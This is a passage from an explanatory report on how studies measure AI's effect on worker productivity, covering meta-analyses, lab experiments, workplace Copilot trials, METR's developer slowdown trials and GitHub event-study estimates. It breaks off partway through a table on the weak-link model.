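Researchers who study people working with AI use *augmentation* to mean the gain of a person with AI over a person alone, and *synergy* to mean the gain over whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. In Merali's experiment, people with the strongest models showed augmentation of 0.8 points and negative synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of experiments on both in a meta-analysis. AI agents search for papers, check whether they qualify and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear. It measures effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the average person in one group scored half a standard deviation above the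 average in the other.

| | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | People alone | The better of people alone and AI alone |
| Experiments in the 2026 analysis | 451 | 54 |
| Pooled effect, 2026 | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Pooled effect, 2024 | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 |

The 2024 figures come from an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, which covered mostly older, non-generative AI and almost entirely different experiments. Both found that, on average, AI helps people, but people with AI do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

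The fall in synergy from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that people have become worse at working with AI. The new interval includes the old figure, so the change may be due to chance. Even if the fall is real, it could have happened because AI alone improved faster than people working with AI. In Merali's experiment, stronger models raised the AI-only grades but did not change the assisted grades.

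The averages of 0.53 and 0.35 also can't be added to show that the better performer beats unaided people by 0.88, because they come from different sets of experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those may differ systematically from the rest.

The definition of synergy also biases estimates of it slightly downwards. Suppose people alone and AI alone perform equally well, and an experiment has 50 scores for each. One mean will be higher by chance, and it will overstate the true level by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That is too small to explain −0.35, but it matters for an experiment that reports synergy close to zero.

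Effects also vary widely around the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that, for both augmentation and synergy, more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences in effect rather than chance. People gained most from AI when the AI alone outperformed people alone. Synergy was higher, though not necessarily positive, when people and AI handled different parts of the task. These patterns are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The pooled effects also combine speed, accuracy and creativity on a single scale, so a g of 0.53 cannot be converted into minutes saved or extra output.

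### Who takes part and who grades

The average effect in an experiment depends on who signs up, even when the task, tool and comparator stay the same. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, designed an experiment to measure this. In late 2025, they asked 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 to diagnose a business problem from several documents and reply to an email from an imaginary boss. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

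The researchers recruited one group with at most a high-school diploma or less than half of a further degree, and another that had completed more than half of one. AI raised the scores of the less educated group by 1.24 standard deviations and those of the more educated group by 0.83. This cut the more educated group's lead from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14.

The sample contained 520 less educated and 654 more educated people, and the average effect was about 1.01. Had the researchers recruited only the more educated group, they would have reported 0.83. With four less educated people for every more educated one, they would have reported 1.16. Each figure is correct, but only for a similar mix of people. Noy and Zhang recruited only college-educated professionals, so 0.83 is the closer comparison for their result.

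Cruces and colleagues told participants not to leave the experiment's web page, and their software recorded whether anyone did. Their control group therefore worked without the web searches that Peng and colleagues allowed, which probably made the assistant's effect larger.

Effects in standard deviations are also hard to compare, because the spread of scores depends on the sample and the scoring. Noy and Zhang's 18% rise in quality was 0.45 standard deviations, while the consultants' 32% rise was about three standard deviations of the control group's scores. The consultants' gain is therefore almost seven times as large in standard deviations, but less than twice as large in percentages. The consultants were a select group, and each one's score was an average of up to 18 answers, which evens out stronger and weaker answers. Both features narrow the spread of scores, which makes the effect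 larger in standard deviations even if AI helps no more.

The measured gain also depends on the grader. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had the shoe tasks graded both by people with a business background and by GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, consultants with AI scored 1.3 to 1.5 points higher than the control group according to the people and 1.2 to 1.3 points higher according to GPT-4. But the people gave the control group 4.4 and GPT-4 gave it 7.1, so the rise was 30% to 34% by the people's grades and 17% to 19% by GPT-4's. When designers with footwear experience rated only the creativity of the first answers, the rise was 12% to 14%.

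Later authors do not always use the current figure. Imas's list gives a 40% gain in quality for the consultants, which comes from the 2023 working paper. Cruces and colleagues cite the 2026 publication for gains "exceeding 40%", although its text gives an average of 32%.

### Changing only the model

When a later study finds a larger effect than an earlier one, readers often credit the newer model. An experiment that randomly assigns the model can test this explanation because the people, tasks and graders stay the same, and Merali has run two such experiments.

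In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Using a model cut the average time from 601 to 414 seconds, or 31%. Among translators with a model, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The effect of a better model, like the effect of having AI at all, depends on who uses it. Translators who had been slower than average on an unaided test saved 21.1% for each tenfold increase, while the faster ones saved 4.9%.

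In Merali's 2025 experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, each additional year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. The estimated cut from a tenfold increase in computing power was about 6%, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.31). The 8% figure may overstate the effect of model progress. Merali gave the control group, which had no AI, a release date of November 2022, the earliest in the data, so the trend probably includes part of the effect of having AI at all.

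Newer models saved more time on analysis and writing (10.7% a year) than on tasks with several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it (4.8%, not statistically significant). Participants had only a text chat window with limited access to tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about the AI agents that now carry out such steps themselves.

The yearly figure gives a rough scale for judging gaps between studies. A saving of 8% is a little over 8 log points, so two years of model progress would account for about 17. The gap between the 26% gain and the 19% slowdown is more than twice that. The slowdown trial also used the newer models, so model progress should have improved its result. Other differences between the studies must have more than offset that improvement.

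Merali also tried to update older results with these estimates. The translation paper starts from a 14% gain among customer-support agents, who used a model from 2020 or 2021, and Noy and Zhang's 40% with ChatGPT. It estimates that the same studies would have found 25.5% and 54.9% with the best models of late 2024. The calculation assumes that other jobs respond to better models in the same proportion as translation, but the paper's 2025 successor found a weaker response in other professions. It also treats the two starting figures as the same quantity, although the 14% is an output gain and the 40% is a time saving.

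### Why set tasks tend to show larger effects

AI tends to have larger effects on set tasks than in daily work, partly because of how researchers choose the tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the shoe tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 could produce good answers from simple prompts, and they designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance. Because they chose the tasks this way, neither the gain on the shoe tasks nor the loss on the brand task measures the effect of AI on consulting as a whole.

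Noy and Zhang say their tasks suited ChatGPT because each fitted into a short prompt, called for clear and fairly generic writing, and required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Participants also earned bonuses for quality and could leave once they had finished, whereas an office worker who finishes early may get more work, or may want to be seen making an effort. Noy and Zhang expected the effects in real jobs to be "somewhat lower". Two weeks later, users rated ChatGPT's usefulness in their own work at 3.7 out of 5 on average, down from 4.4 in the experiment.

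Imas adds that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to do the task with it, while only 36% of workers in a Boston Consulting Group survey felt properly trained. An experiment on a single task also leaves out other parts of a job, such as meetings, reviews and waiting for colleagues.

Other features of laboratory experiments can make the measured effect smaller than the effect at work. Peng and colleagues introduced Copilot with a one-minute video, so participants had no time to learn it well. Vaccaro and colleagues found smaller gains among crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, than among other participants. Experiments that use a chat window also capture little of what an agent can do with access to a company's files and software. The effect measured on a set task is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the effect at work.

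Laboratory experiments are better at showing how an effect changes when researchers vary one thing at a time. Merali's tasks were not a representative sample of consulting, but they were the same for every model, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than the overall size of the gain. The same is true of the comparison between education groups in Argentina. Researchers have to measure people doing a real job to find the size of the gain in that job.

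## Trials and staged introductions in workplaces

Researchers who study AI in real jobs depend on employers, or on professionals willing to change how they work temporarily. Employers usually decide who gets the tool, when, and for how long. Some workers never try it, and some who are supposed to go without it use it anyway. All of this changes the size of the measured effect, so two workplace studies can disagree partly because of how the companies ran them.

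### A staged introduction in customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied a large customer-support operation that gave its agents an AI assistant in stages. They compared agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14%, and highly skilled agents gained less than others.

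Researchers usually analyse a staged introduction with difference-in-differences. Suppose Team A gets an AI assistant in March and Team B gets it in June. Between February and April, Team A goes from 10 cases a day per person to 13, while Team B goes from 12 to 13. Team B improved without the assistant, perhaps because April's cases were easier, so researchers subtract its rise of 1 from Team A's rise of 3. They conclude that the assistant added 2 cases a day per person, about 18% more than the 11 Team A would otherwise have reached.

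The method assumes that both teams would have improved by the same amount without the assistant. That would be wrong if, for example, managers gave the assistant first to a team that was already improving faster. Random assignment avoids this problem, and Cui and colleagues see its absence as the main weakness of the customer-support study.

The larger gains among weaker agents could arise because AI helps them more each time they use it, or because they use it more. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the highest-performing fifth, which is some evidence of heavier use. Two companies with equally useful assistants could therefore report different average effects because one employs more agents who rely on the assistant.

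### Copilot at three companies

The 26% figure for developers comes from experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer ran to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot suggested code as developers typed. Microsoft and Accenture gave a randomly chosen group access and made everyone else wait. The manufacturer invited all its developers to use Copilot within about six weeks, in random order.

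Cui and colleagues counted each developer's weekly pull requests, commits and builds (attempts to compile code into a working program). The table shows the estimated effects of using Copilot, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | Jul to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 | |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 | |
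| Encouragement to use Copilot | Emails | Emails, training, nudges from managers | None | |
| Weekly pull requests per developer beforehand | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 | |
| Effect on pull requests | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) | +26% (10) |
| Effect on commits | +18% (11) | −4% (22) | No data | +14% (10) |
| Effect on builds | +23% (14) | +92% (27) | No data | +38% (13) |

The combined figures weight each company's result in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise results count for more. For pull requests, Microsoft gets 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%, although 62% of the developers in the final sample worked for the manufacturer. The well-known 26% figure therefore mostly reflects Microsoft's result.

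The standard errors are large because many developers complete no pull requests in a typical week. Developers completed one in only 37% of weeks at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture. Chance alone could therefore explain the spread from 18% to 54%.

The amount of work in a pull request also differs between the companies. Accenture's developers change the live code of outside clients, so each pull request goes through several stages of review and developers submit far fewer of them. Microsoft's 27% increase is about twelve extra pull requests per developer per year, and Accenture's 18% is about one.

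Accenture also started an earlier experiment in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot reduced pull requests by 39% among those who stayed, with a standard error of 37 points. They leave this result out of the headline figure because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not log when the control group began using Copilot. Including it would lower the combined effect from 26% to 21%.

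The effects on quality also differed. Microsoft's reviewers approved about 10% more of the pull requests they looked at, while at Accenture the share of builds that compiled fell by 17%. A benchmark based on the number of pull requests leaves out both results.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

When Microsoft offered Copilot to half of its developers, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%. Researchers can therefore report either of two effects. The effect of the offer is the average effect on everyone given access, including those who ignored it. The effect of use is the average effect on people who used the tool because they were given access.

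Suppose the invented office offers its AI tool to 100 employees, chosen at random, and 40 of them use it. As a group, the 100 write 10% more summaries than the control group. If the offer made no difference to the 60 who ignored it, the 40 users produced the whole gain, so they must be writing 25% more. The general formula is

effect of use = (average outcome of those offered the tool − average outcome of those not offered it) ÷ (share of those offered it who use it − share of those not offered it who use it)

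If 15% of the control group had also found a way to use the tool, the difference in take-up would be only 25 percentage points, and the same 10% would imply that using the tool had a 40% effect.

At Microsoft, over the first 29 weeks, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, and the estimated effect of use was 22%. These figures imply an average difference in take-up of about 18 percentage points. Take-up had reached 44% by the end of the period, but most of those users had joined only in the last few weeks. Dividing 3.9% by the final 44% would give an effect of use of only 9%.

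At Accenture, where managers encouraged developers to use Copilot, offering it raised pull requests by 9.4% and using it raised them by 19%. Accenture ranks above Microsoft on the effect of the offer and below it on the effect of use, but the estimates are too uncertain for either ranking to mean much.

The formula assumes that an offer affects only the people who use the tool. That assumption might fail if Accenture's training sessions changed how people worked in other ways, or if users passed on what they learned to colleagues. The result also depends on the definition of use. Cui and colleagues count a developer as a user from the first time they try Copilot, even if they later stop using it.

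The effect of use also applies only to people who take up the tool because it was offered to them. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers at Accenture may have adopted Copilot to satisfy their managers, while those at Microsoft were freer to adopt it because they expected to benefit. If so, the estimated effects of using Copilot at the two companies apply to different kinds of people.

The paper contains several estimates of the effect on pull requests:

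| Estimate | How Cui and colleagues calculated it | Change in pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of use, weighted | Random offers, with more weight on weeks when take-up differed most | +26.1% (10.3) |
| Effect of use, unweighted | Random offers, with no extra weight on those weeks | +18.7% (15.1) |
| Difference-in-differences | Change in output after developers first used Copilot, whether or not random offers led them to | +6.2% (1.7) |
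| Effect of the offer | Random offers, early months at Microsoft and Accenture only | +4.7% (3.6) |

They prefer the weighted estimate because weeks in which both groups use Copilot equally provide little information about its effect. The weighting particularly emphasizes the period around March 2023 at Microsoft. If Copilot was improving, the weighting also affects which version of the tool the 26% estimate applies to.

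The 14% from customer support is the effect of having access to the assistant, estimated from a staged introduction. Cui and colleagues call their result similar, but the most comparable estimates in the table are 6.2% and 4.7%, less than half as large as the 14%. Support agents may have gained more from their assistant than developers did from Copilot, or they may have used it more.

The same formula can correct laboratory results. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, ChatGPT use differed by 60 to 70 percentage points between the groups. Dividing the average saving of 11 minutes by that difference gives a saving of about 16 to 18 minutes for those who used ChatGPT because of the experiment.

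### A set task inside Google

Google's trial lies between a laboratory experiment and a workplace trial. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 96 of the company's engineers used their usual software to do the same task, adding a service that records messages from an imaginary product. They started from ten files with 474 lines of code. The researchers told half of them to use three AI features in their code editor and the other half to switch them off. Because the instructions were so direct, the effect of being offered the features should be close to the effect of using them.

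Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The 21% quoted in later papers is adjusted for seniority, daily coding hours and how often people already used AI. Its 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more. Adjusting instead for familiarity with the programming language and the type of task gives 26% less time.

The researchers think they found a smaller effect than the 56% in the first Copilot experiment mainly because they recruited full-time Google engineers instead of freelancers. This is plausible, but the task and the AI tool also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the participants.

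The Google trial also gave a weak hint that senior engineers gained more from AI. At Microsoft, by contrast, Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 40% among junior developers and 7% among senior ones. But chance could easily explain either pattern (p = 0.71 at Google and 0.13 at Microsoft), so the results do not contradict each other.

### The slowdown trial

Becker and colleagues paid their 16 developers $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They were allowed to use AI on 136 of the tasks, chosen by coin toss. On those tasks they could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Task times include any changes the developers made after another developer reviewed the work.

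A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, not 19%. The tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without it. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The coefficient β is the difference in log time between the two conditions for tasks with the same forecast. It is about 0.17, or 17 log points, which converts to 19% more time.

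"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" examined 21 possible explanations for why AI slowed developers down and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI, so they kept using it even when it slowed them down. They knew their projects very well, and those projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable: developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over years.

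Most of these explanations concern the setting, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to developers on smaller or less familiar projects. In their data, the slowdown was larger on tasks of a type the developers knew well, which is consistent with that warning.

The interval of 2% to 39% also leaves out how much the effect might vary between trials. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that AI trials vary as much as medical and economic ones. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find that developers take anything from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the probability that AI slows such developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. These results depend heavily on the assumption, but a wide range is reasonable for a trial with 16 participants.

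### Setting the two trials side by side

| | Three companies | Slowdown trial | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,867 developers in their regular jobs | 16 developers with about five years on their projects | Setting |
| Date | 2022 to 2023 | February to June 2025 | Setting |
| Tool | Copilot, as autocomplete | Any AI tool, mostly Cursor with Claude | Cannot be told apart |
| Comparator | No Copilot | No generative AI, but search engines allowed | Design |
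| Outcome measure | Pull requests per week | Time per task, with tasks chosen in advance | Design |
| Random assignment | Developers or teams | Tasks | Design |
| Effect reported | Effect of use | Effect of the offer | Design |

In the slowdown trial, the 19% increase in completion time covers all tasks that allowed AI, but screen recordings show that developers used no AI in about 16% of them. They also used it in about 6% of the tasks that barred it, so AI use differed by about 78 percentage points between the two groups. Dividing the 19% increase, which is about 17 log points, by this difference gives an effect of AI use of about 22 log points, or 25% more time.

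The usual comparison sets an effect of using AI (26% more output) against an effect of being offered it (19% more time), a gap of 40 log points. The gap is about 45 log points if we compare effects of use in both studies, and about 22 if we compare effects of the offer. The gap between offer effects is smaller because few people at Microsoft took up Copilot in the early months, so offering it had little effect there, and not because the two studies found similar effects on people who used AI.

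The difference in control conditions cannot explain the slowdown. The companies withheld only Copilot from their control groups, and Cui and colleagues mention no ban on ChatGPT, which came out less than three months into the Microsoft experiment. The control tasks in the slowdown trial had less AI help than the companies' control groups, which should have made AI look better in that trial.

The outcome measure could explain part of the gap. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 27% and commits by 18%, so the average pull request contained about 7% fewer commits. Developers may have submitted smaller pull requests, in which case 27% overstates the gain, or they may have put more work into each commit. The difference may also be due to chance.

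Randomly assigning tasks instead of people could matter in either direction. A Microsoft developer could spend months adapting to Copilot, whereas the open-source developers had to switch between working with and without AI. On the other hand, setting tasks in advance prevents their number from growing just because AI makes them easy to split.

Experience is the only difference in setting for which both studies provide evidence. The slowdown was larger on familiar types of task, and Copilot raised pull requests by 39% among developers with shorter tenure at Microsoft but by 13% among those with longer tenure. Replacing the 26% with 13% would close about 11 of the 40 log points between the studies' results. This is a rough guide because the difference between the tenure groups is not statistically significant (p = 0.21) and years at a company are not the same as years on a project.

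The tool is the hardest difference to classify. A newer model counts as part of the setting, but a different kind of tool is a different treatment, and so a different design. Cui and colleagues studied one autocomplete tool, while Becker and colleagues allowed any AI, including chat assistants and agents that edit files themselves. The companies could not have tested the tools of 2025 in 2022, so the setting and the design changed together, and the results cannot show how much each contributed.

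### The repeat in late 2025

METR began a larger version of the slowdown trial in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 were new recruits from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones.

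| Group | Estimated change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The studies in the first two rows are the closest to harmonised among the trials in this section. They use the same outcome measure and comparator and include some of the same people, yet their estimates differ by 37 log points. A year of model progress accounted for only about 8 log points in Merali's laboratory experiment, though that experiment did not involve agents.

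But the first row includes six developers who did not return, so some of the change may come from the difference in participants. METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

#### Who refused to take part

More developers declined to join or to return because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant in the first trial replied that he wanted to help but really liked using AI. The trial therefore tends to leave out the developers who expect to gain the most from AI. If they are right, the estimated speedup is too small.

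METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Fewer people would agree to work without AI at the lower rate, so the cut probably made the problem worse. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because the change in who took part came partly from lower pay and partly from better tools. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of that change.

#### Which tasks developers held back

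Developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might be randomly barred from using AI on them. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held some tasks back for this reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two. Over all ten tasks, the time falls from 20 hours to 15.4, a saving of 23%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

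#### Unfinished tasks

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they cannot use AI, the remaining control tasks are easier and quicker, so AI looks less useful than it is. This was not a serious problem in the first trial, where developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it.

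#### Several agents at once

Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which makes their time records unreliable. If someone supervises two agents for an hour, finishes two tasks and records an hour for each, the trial counts two hours of work instead of one, and AI looks slower than it is. If they record only the minutes they spent giving instructions to each agent, they may leave out the time lost switching between tasks, and AI may look faster than it is.

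METR rated the problems with unfinished tasks and time records as less serious than those with who took part and which tasks they submitted. Two other problems got the same lower rating. Some developers chose different types of tasks once they had agents, so time saved may not match value gained. Some also did work of different quality with AI, for example by writing more tests or documentation.

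### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks its late-2025 estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers, because the people and tasks missing from the study are likely to be ones that AI helps most.

The argument depends on whether developers can tell where AI helps. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, which gives some reason to doubt that they can. A developer who refuses to work without AI may be wrong about how much time it saves.

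The late-2025 data offer some support for METR's view. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers made those predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, so they seem to have had some idea of where AI helps, even if they were too optimistic about how much.

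Developers presumably held back the tasks on which they expected to save the most time, so the true speedup was probably larger than the estimate. But the estimate is not a guaranteed minimum, because the problems with time records could have made it too high and the intervals for both groups include a slowdown.

### Why control groups without AI become unrepresentative

This problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose AI saves three developers 10%, 30% and 60% of their time, and all three join a trial, which measures an average saving of 33%. A year later, AI saves them 20%, 50% and 75%, but the last two decline to join a second trial because they refuse to work without AI. The average saving across all three has risen to 48%, but the second trial measures only the remaining developer's 20%. A reader who compared the two trials would conclude that AI had become less useful.

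Experiments that assign tools to people also become weaker when the control group starts using the tools. Microsoft planned a longer experiment but ended it in April 2023, after growing awareness of AI coding tools led members of the control group to ask for Copilot. By January 2024, 64% of the original control group had adopted it, compared with 76% of the treatment group. Researchers can estimate the effect of using a tool by dividing the effect of offering it by the difference in adoption between the groups. Dividing by a difference of 12 percentage points multiplies the effect of the offer, and its standard error, by more than eight.

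Early workplace trials struggled with low demand for the AI tool, while recent ones have trouble finding enough people willing to work without it. Trials with a clean control group were probably easiest to run during a short period in between, which helps explain why so many benchmarks come from tools that are now years old.

### Trials in which everyone has AI

In February 2026, METR listed several alternative trial designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning people instead of tasks to work with or without AI would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but they would be even less willing to join if they might lose AI for the whole trial. It would also be less precise, because it would compare different people instead of each person's own tasks. METR also considered giving every developer the same task, which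 would remove the choice of tasks but make the trial less like ordinary work.

METR has since tested a version of that last idea that doesn't need a control group without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speedup.

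Nobody had to work without AI, so developers who depend on it had much less reason to refuse to take part. But the comparison was with an older AI tool, so the 1.8 figure measures the difference between two models on one task. To compare it with the 19% slowdown or the 26% gain, researchers would also need to know how much faster people complete the same task with Opus 4.6 than with no AI. Measuring that would require a control group working without AI, which has become very hard to recruit.

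## Records of tool use: one dataset, many possible effects

Few developers will now give up AI for a trial, but most leave a detailed record of their work anyway. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use, and followed more than 100,000 developers before and after they took up an AI tool. They applied the same basic approach to three generations of tools:

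- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The data cover people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022.
- Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer supervises. The data cover people who started using them in 2025.
- Autonomous agents take on a task, work alone and submit a pull request. These data also come from people who started in 2025.

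According to GitHub's internal data from November 2025, the method finds only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents, because it relies on public records and the rest used agents only on private projects.

### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

In an event study, researchers line people up by the date of some event, here the first use of a tool, and track what happens before and after it. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had not adopted:

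1. They dated adoption from the first sign of use, such as the start of a Copilot subscription or the first commit to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Claude Code.
2. They looked for developers with no sign of using any of the tools who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. For tools that they dated from Microsoft's records, they matched by week instead. From these candidates they picked the one whose commits over the previous 11 weeks came closest to the adopter's.
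3. They divided each person's weekly output by that person's own average over those 11 weeks, and subtracted the match's result from the adopter's.

Suppose a developer makes 10 commits a week before adopting Claude Code in June 2025 and 22 a week some months later. The developer matched to her made 10 a week before June 2024 and 11 afterwards. The estimated effect is her 120% increase minus the matched developer's 10% increase, or 110%.

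The match has to be busy on the same date because developers often try new tools during busy spells, when their output would have been high anyway. The match comes from a year earlier because a supposed non-adopter in 2025 might be using AI without leaving a trace in public code, as many developers do, which would make the effect look too small. Real non-adopters in 2025 might also be less active developers, which would make the effect look too large. The one-year shift also balances holidays and other seasonal patterns.

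But this method also counts year-to-year increases in output from other causes as effects of the tool. If better chatbots alone would have taken the developer in the example from 10 commits to 13, the estimated effect of Claude Code would still include most of that rise. Adopters and their matches followed similar paths in the weeks before adoption, which is reassuring, but this cannot show what adopters would have done afterwards without the tool.

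Prior-year controls also give each generation of tools a different comparison group. Copilot subscribers are matched with controls from 2021, when hardly anyone had an AI coding tool, while agent users are matched with controls mostly from 2024, when chatbots and autocomplete were common.

This complicates the study's best-known result, that commits rise by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when interactive agents are added and by 180% when autonomous agents are added too. Demirer and colleagues get 180% by adding the separate effects (36 + 109 + 34, rounded). But if the agent users already had autocomplete, their gains started from a higher level, and compounding the effects would give about 230%. The samples also differ. The Copilot subscribers made about 18 commits a week beforehand, and the agent users about 6.

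### Six outcomes and six answers

The study measures output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, which are packaged versions of a project for people to install. The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Outcome per week | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
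| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

A writer could quote almost any of these figures as "the" effect of AI on developers. Quartz (2026) led its report with 741% and 20%. Eastwood's summary for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, gave 40% for autocomplete, which is the rounded effect on commits. The effect also depends on when it is measured. In the first ten weeks, autocomplete raised commits by 61% and autonomous agents added 85%, but Demirer and colleagues prefer the later figures because people experiment with a new tool at first.

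The 741% and 20% figures are hard to compare directly because they come from different groups of developers. A percentage change can't be calculated from a starting level of zero, so the release figure includes only developers whose projects had a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. It covers about 14,000 adoptions, compared with about 119,000 for the lines-of-code figure.

The 741% is also an average of individual percentages, so people who started from very little strongly influence it. For each outcome, Demirer and colleagues split developers into ten equal groups by how much they had produced beforehand and estimated the effect of interactive agents in each group.

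| Output before adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-lowest tenth | +1,985% | +381% | +146% | +54% |
| Fifth tenth | +220% | +91% | +86% | +35% |
| Second-highest tenth | +14% | +25% | +26% | +10% |

Among developers who already produced a lot, agents raised lines of code by 14% and releases by 10%. Demirer and colleagues describe the shrinking of the effect from code to releases as robust across activity levels. This is true from pull requests to releases, but most of the gap between the effects on lines of code and on releases comes from people who had written little code before.

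Demirer and colleagues accept that wordier AI code may inflate lines and files, but argue it cannot affect commits, pull requests or releases. If AI led people to split their work into smaller commits or pull requests, those counts would rise, and the true shrinking would be even larger than the table shows.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Weaker apps could explain this, but so could users' limited attention, and the data are not enough to tell which. Measured by use, AI's effect on software output so far could therefore be close to zero.

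### The weak-link explanation

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking with a model in which each stage of software production needs both the output of the previous stage and some human effort, such as review. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, the later stages limit the gain in the final product.

How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution between extra code and human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so extra code hardly makes up for a shortage of review. With that value, the model gives a simple rule for passing a gain from one stage to the next. If G is the ratio of output with AI to output without it at one stage, the ratio at the next stage is

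G(next) = [0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that a small rise at one stage, such as 1%, leads to a 0.75% rise at the next. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so G starts at 3.28. Applying the rule gives 1.54 for files (a gain of 54%), applying it again gives 1.30 for commits, and so on. The table compares the model's predictions with the estimated effects.

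| Outcome | Autocomplete: estimated | Autocomplete: model | Interactive agents: estimated | Interactive agents: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
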